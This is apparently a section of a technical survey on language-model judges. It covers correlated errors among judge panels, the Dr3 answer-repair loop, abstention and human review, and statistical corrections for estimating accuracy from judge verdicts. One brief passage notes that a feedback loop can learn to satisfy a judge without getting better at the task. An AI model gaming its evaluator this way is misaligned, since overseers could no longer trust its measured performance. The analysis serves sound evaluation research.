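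The formula fails because an incorrect answer that one off-topic check misses is usually on-topic, so a second check will probably miss it too. Suppose that each check flags 85.2% of off-topic answers and 7.0% of on-topic but wrong ones, and that their errors are independent within each group. The two checks together then have a specificity of only 41.8%, and half of the gain over a single check comes from on-topic but wrong answers that the second check flags by accident.

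Replacing the verdict with a score would not remove this limit, because no threshold can separate two answers that fit the question equally well.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Judges with broader tasks also share mistakes. Researchers often measure this by calculating the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

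effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.8 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

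*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. The three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, came from different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate. However, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling online shopping data, found a similar problem in a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt.

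| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this happened more with more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

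Rewording the prompt adds little. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles shared errors as often as judges with the same style. They also found that judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but fewer on another.

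Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On 84 of the ratings that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. Human raters also disagreed on some of these items.

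Mixing strong and weak judges made errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% of the three frontier judges from different companies. It may be better to pair an off-topic check with an accurate judge that reads the retrieved passages, because that judge could flag on-topic answers that the passages don't support.

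## What happens after a flag: retry, repair or abstain

After the judge flags an answer, the system can try the question again, withhold the answer or send the question to a person. The judge's mistakes have different consequences in each case. Dr3, a system by Gao and colleagues, tries again. Its Corrector component revises flagged answers, starting at the end of the chain of reasoning and working backwards.

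### Dr3's correction loop

The Corrector has three stages:

1. Re-Compose. The model keeps its searches and conclusions but writes the final answer again, starting from a hint such as "The answer is not Edinburgh".
2. Re-Solve. The Corrector goes back to the last sub-question and swaps the retrieved passage for another from the search tool's ranking. The model draws a new conclusion and continues to a new answer. If three replacement passages fail, the Corrector moves back one sub-question and tries again, until it has dealt with the first.
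3. Re-Decompose. The model receives the question and its original plan, which the prompt presents as the work of a student who has made mistakes. It criticizes the plan, writes a better one and answers the question from the start.

The Discriminator checks every new answer, and the loop stops as soon as one passes. Some answers in the final results still had flags, so the system evidently returns an answer even when every stage fails.

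In the worked example for the third stage, the question is whether Level 3 Communications has its headquarters further west than Advanced Micro Devices. The student plans to find out which company is further west, but that would produce a company's name, and the question needs a yes or no answer. The new plan is to find out whether Level 3 is further west.

Gao and colleagues give two examples of successful repairs, both from the first stage. In the question about the Baltimore Ravens' general manager, the hint that the answer was not "Yes" led the model to give his name, Ozzie Newsome. In the question about the developer of the dictator game, the model changed "Los Angeles, California" to "American". The second repair may still be wrong, because the model had named the developer as Michael Pagano, whereas economists usually trace the game to a 1986 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch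 and Richard Thaler. "American" is a nationality, so it would pass the Discriminator whether or not it was correct.

### What the loop gained

Dr3 raised exact match from 31.0% to 33.8% on HotpotQA and from 35.6% to 38.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each test had 500 questions, so the gains are 14 and 16 more correct answers. The looser measure, which allows extra words, also rose by 3.4 and 3.0 points, so the Corrector did more than tidy the wording.

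Gao and colleagues also ran the loop on HotpotQA with only some of its stages. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Stages used | Exact match | Flagged by the Discriminator | Off-topic according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% (155) | 23.69% (118) | 23.09% (115) |
| Re-Compose | 32.0% (160) | 18.07% (90) | Not reported |
| Re-Compose and Re-Solve | 33.4% (167) | 9.83% (49) | Not reported |
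| All three | 33.8% (169) | 7.42% (37) | 10.24% (51) |

Re-Solve added the most correct answers, seven, which makes sense because search failures were the most common cause of off-topic answers. Re-Compose added five, more than Gao and colleagues expected, since only 7% of off-topic answers had gone wrong in the composition step. They suggest that the hint makes the model reread its whole record and notice earlier mistakes, as it did in both repairs printed in the paper. Re-Decompose added only two (0.4 points), but it received only the questions that the other two stages had failed to fix. These counts are too small to rank the stages with confidence.

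### The extra model calls

The loop can be expensive. Suppose the model needs one call for each stretch of text it writes between searches, and a question has two sub-questions. If no answer ever passes, the calls add up as follows:

| Step | Model calls, including verdicts |
|---|---|
| First answer and verdict | 4 |
| Re-Compose | 2 |
| Re-Solve, second sub-question, three passages | 6 |
| Re-Solve, first sub-question, three passages | 9 |
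| Re-Decompose | 5 |
| Total | 26 |

The total grows quickly with the length of the chain, because a new passage for an early sub-question means redoing all the later ones. With seven sub-questions, the most that Gao and colleagues allowed, it would be 126.

Most answers pass the first time and need only one extra call. If every question had two sub-questions, the flag counts in the ablation imply an average of about 3.6 to 4.7 extra calls per question, on top of the three for the original answer. By this estimate, Dr3 used more than twice as many calls as ReAct+ to gain 2.8 points. The true number of calls was probably higher, because off-topic answers tended to come from longer chains.

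### Most repaired answers were still wrong

According to the experts, off-topic answers fell by 64, or 12.9 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 14. The other 50 must have become on-topic but wrong, which raised the number of such answers from 228 to 278.

Users can spot an off-topic answer more easily than a wrong answer that is on topic. Someone who asks which languages Sacagawea's son spoke can see that "Edinburgh" isn't a language, and may search again. If the system replaces it with "Spanish", the error is much harder to notice. For a user who would have ignored the off-topic answers, the loop produced about 50 new misleading answers and 14 correct ones.

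More retries would not have solved this problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system ends up with a correct answer if it makes up to N independent attempts and uses one that the judge accepts. If P is the accuracy among passed answers and f is the share of attempts that the judge flags, then for questions of equal difficulty:

chance of success = P × (1 − fᴺ)

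With ReAct+ and the Discriminator, 39.7% of accepted answers are correct (P) and 23.7% of all answers are flagged (f). The chance of success is 37.5% with two attempts and 39.2% with three. More attempts can't raise it above 39.7%, because the Discriminator accepts most wrong answers, so a retry can produce a wrong answer that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that more computation can't separate false passes from true ones.

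Dr3 fell well short of 39.7%, probably because the questions it retried were harder than average. Iyengar gives an example from competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

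### Selecting for the judge's misses

Before the loop, the Discriminator counted 118 off-topic answers and the experts counted 115. After the loop, the Discriminator counted 37 and the experts counted 51.

The initial agreement was partly luck, because the Discriminator had missed 17 off-topic answers and wrongly flagged about 20 on-topic ones, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. The loop keeps retrying a wrongly flagged answer until some answer passes, but it never retries an off-topic answer that passed the first time. If the experts labelled those 17 answers off-topic again, they made up a third of the remaining off-topic answers, compared with 15% at the start.

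A retry loop can also create new misses, because the judge may accept a bad answer on any retry. If the Discriminator independently passed 14.8% of off-topic answers, it would have a 72% chance of passing at least one of eight off-topic retries. Dr3 probably had few new misses. Apart from the original 17 misses, only 34 off-topic answers remained, and the Discriminator was still flagging 37 answers, most of which were presumably among those 34.

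The risk is greater when the system can learn what the judge accepts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises prompts using a judge's written objections, and warns that such a loop can satisfy the judge without getting better at the task. The system allows up to three attempts at each kind of retry before restoring the last good version. Dr3's hint contains only the rejected answer, not the Discriminator's THOUGHT, which gives the model less to imitate.

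A second judge would catch only some of the first judge's misses, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. So people also need to label some of the final answers, as Gao and colleagues' experts did.

Another option is to generate several answers and choose the best, instead of stopping at the first that passes, but this requires a judge that can rank answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated moderately with the reference labels overall (0.47), but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The Discriminator would have a more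 basic problem, because it can't rank one on-topic answer above another.

### When a retry is worth making

A retry can repair a wrong answer, but it can also ruin a correct one that the judge flagged by mistake. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out how accurate the flags have to be. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs and D the share of flagged correct answers that it damages. Replacing every flagged answer with its retry raises accuracy only if:

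flag precision > D / (R + D)

Hegde tested retrying flagged answers with LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on school mathematics problems. A detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, 473 of them wrong. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) but spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones (74.6%), for a net gain of eight. At these rates, retrying breaks even when 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and here 87.6% were. A perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers from the same number of retries, so Hegde concludes that the main obstacle was repair.

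Dr3's repair rate was similar. The Discriminator flagged 114 wrong answers and four correct ones, and the net gain was 14 correct answers. If answers that passed the first time stayed the same, the Corrector repaired between 14 and 18 of the wrong ones (12% to 16%), depending on how many of the four correct ones it damaged. If it damaged all four, retrying would break even at a flag precision of 86%. The actual precision was 96.6%, so retrying was worthwhile by this measure.

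Retrying would not be worthwhile for a much more accurate system. With the same error rates and the worst-case damage, retries would start to lower accuracy once the system was right about 67% of the time, or about 78% if the Corrector damaged only two of the four correct answers. Both thresholds are well below 93%, the accuracy at which half of the Discriminator's flags would be wrong, because a retry was much more likely to ruin a correct answer than to repair a wrong one.

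The hint in Re-Compose makes a mistaken flag especially likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question is who is older, James Worthy or Danny Green, and the Discriminator flags the correct answer, James Worthy. The hint then rules out James Worthy, which leaves only Danny Green. The Discriminator will probably pass that wrong answer.

Developers can measure R and D directly. In the design of *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), each flag on an answer drawn from a structured database triggers one retry. A wrong answer that becomes right counts as fixed, and a right answer that becomes wrong counts as corrupted. The experiment compares retry messages that identify the fault with general requests to check again, to test whether the explanation helps.

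Repair rates can be much higher than Dr3's when a system can test its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten language models that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The models checked almost every solution they completed. On average, they detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions, passed 90.3% of the right ones and repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% across models. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one.

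These models are years newer than text-davinci-002 and the tasks are different, so the comparison can't show why they repaired more. One likely reason is that running a program produces specific evidence of the problem, such as an error message naming a missing database, while ReAct+ receives only the verdict that its answer is unacceptable.

### When feedback makes answers worse

A judge that lacks the information it needs can give harmful feedback. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, which compared judges with and without source material, also tested what happened when a system acted on their comments. Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to HaluEval questions once, and a program compared the results with the dataset's answers. Before revision, 77% of the answers were correct.

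| Feedback to the model | Correct after revision |
|---|---|
| Comments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the source | 73% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 74% |
| Comments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the source | 78% |
| A perfect report of which answers were wrong | 81% |

Comments from the judge without the source made the system worse. But their effect could not be distinguished from that of a bare instruction to revise, so the pressure to change an answer may have caused most of the damage. The perfect report resembles Dr3's hint with a judge that never errs, and even the perfect report repaired only a small share of the wrong answers.

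The benefit of seeing the source depended on the judge. Gemini's small gain could have been due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the judge couldn't see the source and rose by 15.7 points when it could. A judge that has read the source can include facts from it in its comments, so some of this gain may have come from new information rather than better error detection.

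Repeated feedback can make the damage worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also had models revise their responses to detailed instructions, using comments from a judge that was not shown those instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round and to 68.3% after three. Most judges in real use have more information than this one did, since they are at least given the user's request.

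Models sometimes give up a correct answer because a reviewer's objection sounds convincing. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles. The reviewer wrongly objected that the reasoning counted too many circles, and the model changed its answer to 7.

Rewriting a whole answer also risks spoiling parts that were fine. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), a program checked whether two models had followed instructions and triggered repairs when they had not. Human annotators considered 57 of 60 original answers usable. That number fell to 36 after the models retried the whole answer, and to 45 after they changed only the faulty part. Dr3 reduces this risk by trying the smallest change first, though a short answer such as "1974" has no good part to preserve.

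### Replacing the evidence

Re-Solve gives the model something new to read, which should be safer than asking it to reconsider the same evidence. Experiments in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) support this. The paper tested a ReAct system on 300 HotpotQA questions, sometimes replacing its search results with misleading ones. On the main score, F1, which gives partial credit for matching words, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 when all the results were misleading. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, so accurate results from later searches recovered most of the lost score.

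Rejecting bad evidence without replacing it was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results and added a check that ran each search twice. If the two results shared too few words, the model received a message that there were no results.

| Share of results corrupted | Change in F1, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in F1, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
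| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the check never accepted a corrupted result, but the gains were modest. After a rejection, the model had to rely on what it already knew. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 without search results, so it had little knowledge to use. The study's results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation, since the check helped most on questions the model could answer from memory.

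Re-Solve's alternatives are the next passages in the search tool's ranking. These can help if the right passage is near the top, but not if it is missing from the collection or the search query was wrong. A retry loop should also stop when it is making no progress. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends telling the model what failed, limiting the number of attempts, and ending the loop if a reply repeats. The system can then pass the case to a stronger model or a person.

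### Withholding the answer or asking a person

A system that abstains tells the user it could not find an answer. Gashkov, Eltsova and colleagues tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Judges for SPARQL Query Correctness*, using systems that turn questions into database queries. A language model judged whether each query matched the question, and the user received no answer if the model judged that it didn't. Their score is the average over all questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

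One system produced 130 correct and 308 incorrect queries in English, for a score of −0.41. After filtering by the model Mistral Large, 113 correct and 47 incorrect queries remained, and the score rose to 0.15. But because the score doesn't penalize unanswered questions, filtering by the small model Qwen 2.5 7B also raised it above zero, to 0.01, while leaving only seven correct queries and one incorrect one. A developer would also need to report how many correct answers remain, as Gashkov and colleagues do.

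The same score gives a rough comparison of the options for ReAct+ on HotpotQA. The fourth row assumes that none of the 37 answers still flagged after the loop was correct. The last row assumes that a person answers every flagged question correctly.

| What the system does | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every first answer | 155 | 343 | 0 | −0.38 |
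| Withholds flagged answers | 151 | 229 | 118 | −0.16 |
| Uses Dr3's loop | 169 | 329 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Uses the loop, then withholds answers still flagged | 169 | 292 | 37 | −0.25 |
| Sends flagged questions to a person | 269 | 229 | 0 | 0.08 |

Withholding flagged answers scored better than retrying them because most retries produced another wrong answer. Dr3's retry loop gave 18 more correct answers than withholding did, but also 100 more wrong ones. Retrying would be better only if a wrong answer did less than 18% as much harm as a correct answer did good. That could be true in a trivia game, but it is unlikely when people act on the answers.

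Some systems can either try again or abstain. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system, tested on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, that keeps searching while evidence is missing. It abstains if important parts of the question still lack support when it runs out of attempts. The judge in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) can approve an answer, request a revision or abstain. If it still can't approve the answer in the final round, it has to reply "I Don't Know".

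Specificity limits every option, because the 229 wrong answers that the Discriminator passed reach users whatever the system does with flagged answers. It matters again in a retry loop, because the judge also has to catch wrong answers among the new attempts. Low sensitivity does the most harm when the system withholds flagged answers, since every false flag keeps a correct answer from the user. A retry may recover some of these answers. If a person reviews the flagged answers instead, they can approve the correct ones, so a false flag mainly takes up the reviewer's time.

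These differences matter more for accurate systems. In the earlier example, a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the Discriminator flags about 23 correct answers and 33 wrong ones. Withholding the flagged answers removes all 56. Retrying them at Dr3's repair rate would correct five of the wrong answers, but in the worst case it would also spoil all 23 correct ones. A person who reviewed all 56 could keep the 23 correct answers and fix the 33 wrong ones.

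A stricter judge takes more of the reviewer's time. At Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar cell questions, it would flag 276 correct answers and 89 wrong ones. Few services could accept withholding that many correct answers. A team that could review all 365 flagged answers might still prefer this judge, because it would miss only 11 wrong answers, compared with 67 for the Discriminator.

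## Estimating a system's accuracy from the judge's verdicts

A judge can read thousands of answers for the price of a few human labels, but the share it passes can be far from the system's accuracy. The Discriminator passed 380 of 498 answers (76.3%), but only 155 of the 498 (31.1%) were correct.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The answers a judge passes are a mixture of correct answers and incorrect ones it missed. If a is the system's accuracy:

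pass rate = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

For ReAct+, this is 0.311 × 0.974 + 0.689 × 0.668 = 0.763. Solving the equation for a gives:

a = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

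With the Discriminator's unrounded rates, the formula gives 0.095 / 0.307, or 31.1%. This must match the true accuracy because the rates came from the same 498 answers, so it checks only the algebra. The correction is useful when the judge evaluates unlabelled answers. If the Discriminator passed 85% of a new system's answers, the estimate would be 0.182 / 0.307, or 59.5%.

A system that got everything wrong would have a pass rate of 66.8%, and one that got everything right would have a pass rate of 97.4%. The correction estimates accuracy from where the observed pass rate falls between these two rates, so a pass rate of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of about three fifths. The raw pass rate overstates accuracy for any system that is right less than about 96% of the time.

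### The price of a weak judge

The denominator of the formula is Youden's J. With a J of 0.31, the correction multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 3.3. If the 85% came from 1,000 answers, chance alone could move it by 2.2 percentage points either way, which would move the estimated accuracy by 7.2 points.

The judge's two error rates are also estimates. Let p be the pass rate on n new answers, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct labelled answers, and t the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect ones. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

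[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels. For the new system, the 95% interval is 49% to 72%. Running the judge on an unlimited number of answers would only narrow it to 52% to 69%, because the judge's error rates would still be estimated from the 498 labelled answers.

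In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of accuracy where the judge's false passes and false failures nearly cancelled out.

A developer could get an equally narrow interval by labelling about 75 of the new system's answers and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when correcting the judge's verdicts gives a narrower interval than using the same number of labels directly on the system being tested. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and a judge just above that threshold helps only when the system's accuracy is near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is right at the threshold, having scored about 85% on both when it had the source passage.

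None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test. The Discriminator fails it at every level of accuracy. Its corrected pass rate is worth using only when the labels already exist and nobody can label the new system's answers.

### Dividing the labels

The two error rates don't contribute equally to the uncertainty, so it can help to label more answers of one kind than the other. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of, say, ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then dividing the remaining labels so that:

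m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − t) / (1 − s)]

This rule is derived for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%. For the Discriminator and a pass rate of 85%, it gives about nine incorrect answers for every ten correct ones. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives two incorrect answers for every correct one. The results differ mainly because the rule uses the pass rate in place of accuracy, and the two differ greatly for the Discriminator.

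The mistake widens the margin of error only slightly. With 500 labels and unlimited verdicts, the margin would be 8.8 points under the rule and 8.2 points with the better split. Gao and colleagues' sample of 343 incorrect and 155 correct answers happens to be close to the best ratio.

Annotators don't know whether an answer is correct until they label it, so they have to keep drawing answers at random until they have enough correct and incorrect ones. They shouldn't use the judge's flags to find incorrect answers faster, because that sample would make the judge's specificity look too high.

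### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new system's correct answers as it was on the old system's, and likewise for incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the estimate stays unbiased even when the two systems have very different accuracies. They justify the assumption by noting that the judge and its prompt stay the same.

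That isn't enough for an off-topic check, because the Discriminator's specificity depends mostly on what share of the wrong answers are off-topic, and that share depends on the answering system. A stronger system should make fewer off-topic errors, just as stronger models' errors are generally harder for judges to detect.

In the earlier example, only 10% of the newer system's incorrect answers were off-topic, and the Discriminator's specificity fell to 14.8%. The table shows how using the old specificity of 33.2% affects the estimate of that system's accuracy.

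| True accuracy | Pass rate | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.3% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this bias. When sensitivity stays the same, it reduces to:

bias = (1 − a) × (old specificity − new specificity) / old J

Here the last two terms come to 0.184 / 0.307, or 0.60, so the estimate leaves out 60% of the system's errors, however accurate the system is. Labelling more of the old system's answers wouldn't help, because it would only measure the wrong specificity more precisely.

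The accuracy estimate depends heavily on this assumption. At the old specificity, the 85% pass rate implied an accuracy of 59.5%. At a specificity of 14.8%, the judge would pass about 85% of answers even if every answer were wrong, so the same pass rate would imply an accuracy of roughly zero.

Dr3 provides a real but extreme example. After the correction loop, its Discriminator passed 92.6% of answers. Adjusting that pass rate for the Discriminator's original error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 84%, but the exact-match accuracy was 33.8%. The wrong answers left after the loop were mostly ones the Discriminator couldn't detect. It flagged at most 37 of these 329 answers, a specificity of no more than 11%.

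The judge's error rates can also differ between systems of similar accuracy. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge received each model's reasoning with the final answer removed.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
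| Estimate using Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

The main difference was in sensitivity, as the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The raw pass rates also put Gemma behind, but by only 13 points, so the correction made the comparison worse. Even the estimate for Qwen, which used the judge's error rates on Qwen's own answers, was 14 points too low.

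Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share error rates. If it includes zero, that is weaker evidence that they can. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, but Gemma's corrected accuracy was still 8.9 points below Qwen's, with an interval that excluded a tie, even though their true accuracies were within half a point of each other.

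A developer needs labels from the new system to check whether the judge's error rates carry over to it. With those labels, the developer can instead use a method that doesn't rely on error rates measured on another system.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on the system being tested and uses the judge to adjust for chance in which answers people happened to label. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts. For estimating accuracy, the formula is:

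estimate = accuracy on labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people label 100 of the new system's answers and find 60 correct. The judge passes 87% of those answers but only 85% of another 1,000. The labelled sample was probably slightly easier than usual, so the estimate should be slightly below 60%. With λ at 0.53, it is 0.60 + 0.53 × (0.85 − 0.87), or 58.9%.

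Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original version of the method, known as PPI. With m labelled and n unlabelled answers, the value that minimizes the variance is:

λ = n / (n + m) × a(1 − a)J / [p(1 − p)]

In practice, the program estimates this value from the data. When J is near zero, λ is also near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead gives the judge's verdicts more weight when J is small, because it divides by J.

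The next table compares the methods' 95% margins of error for a system with an accuracy of 59.5%, using 100 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The margins come from the standard large-sample formulas. The second judge has the error rates that GPT-4o had on fire-safety questions when it was given the reference answer.

| Method | Discriminator (J = 0.31) | GPT-4o with reference answer (J = 0.82) |
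|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±21.9 points | ±8.1 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±9.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ (best λ) | ±8.8 points | ±6.2 points |

A thousand of the Discriminator's verdicts improve the accuracy estimate about as much as 19 extra human labels would, and unlimited verdicts would improve it about as much as 22. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) similarly reports that, with a fixed number of human comparisons, additional judge verdicts improve precision less and less.

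The better the judge, the more its verdicts narrow the confidence interval. In a test with 100 labelled records of AI agents' behaviour, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that combining the human labels with the judge's verdicts using PPI++ made 90% intervals about 16% narrower than the labels alone did, equivalent to having 143 labels. Treating the judge's verdicts as the truth gave intervals less than half as wide, but they contained the true value less often than they should have.

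The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same system's answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model making the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. A developer who rewrote the judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts agreed with the 100 labels would break this rule, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

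### Which method to use

The 2026 comparisons support using PPI++ when a random sample of the system's own answers is labelled. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples even plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that with yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

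They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and 10% of the votes had labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had an average width of 27 to 30 points with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals almost useless for estimating it. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but by the textbook formula those labels alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added little or nothing.

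Fiedler also found that PPI++ was the most reliable method overall, though not always reliable. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 15 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval began at 5.9, above the true lead.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is better than PPI when the labels come from a different system and the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, because PPI is then biased. With ReAct+'s labels and the new system's pass rate of 85%, PPI would estimate an accuracy of 0.311 + (0.850 − 0.763), or 39.8%, when the right figure under that assumption is 59.5%. Fiedler proves that only λ = 1/J removes this bias, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction. Using labels from another system therefore requires both the multiplication by 3.3 and the assumption that the error rates carry over.

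### Bounding the error rates

Two other approaches use human labels to model the judge's errors more directly. *Beyond Consensus* fits a regression to the judges' biases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) only requires the judge's error rates to lie within certain bounds. Within those bounds, it searches for the combination of system accuracy, judge sensitivity and judge specificity that best explains all the labels and verdicts.

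The method uses the labelled answers to calculate bounds for each error rate. The bounds have a 75% probability of containing the true value, and they narrow as more answers are labelled. In tests involving toxic comments and unsafe responses, using these bounds reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and calculating separate bounds for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The reductions were largest when few answers were labelled.

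Wrong bounds can introduce a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the method fixes each error rate at a single value. For a system that is right 90% of the time, a one-point error in the assumed share of correct answers flagged adds nine times as much bias as a one-point error in specificity. In Gao and colleagues' sample, the 75% range would be about 3 points wide for the share of correct answers flagged and about 6 points wide for specificity. For such an accurate system, the narrower range would still be the larger source of error.
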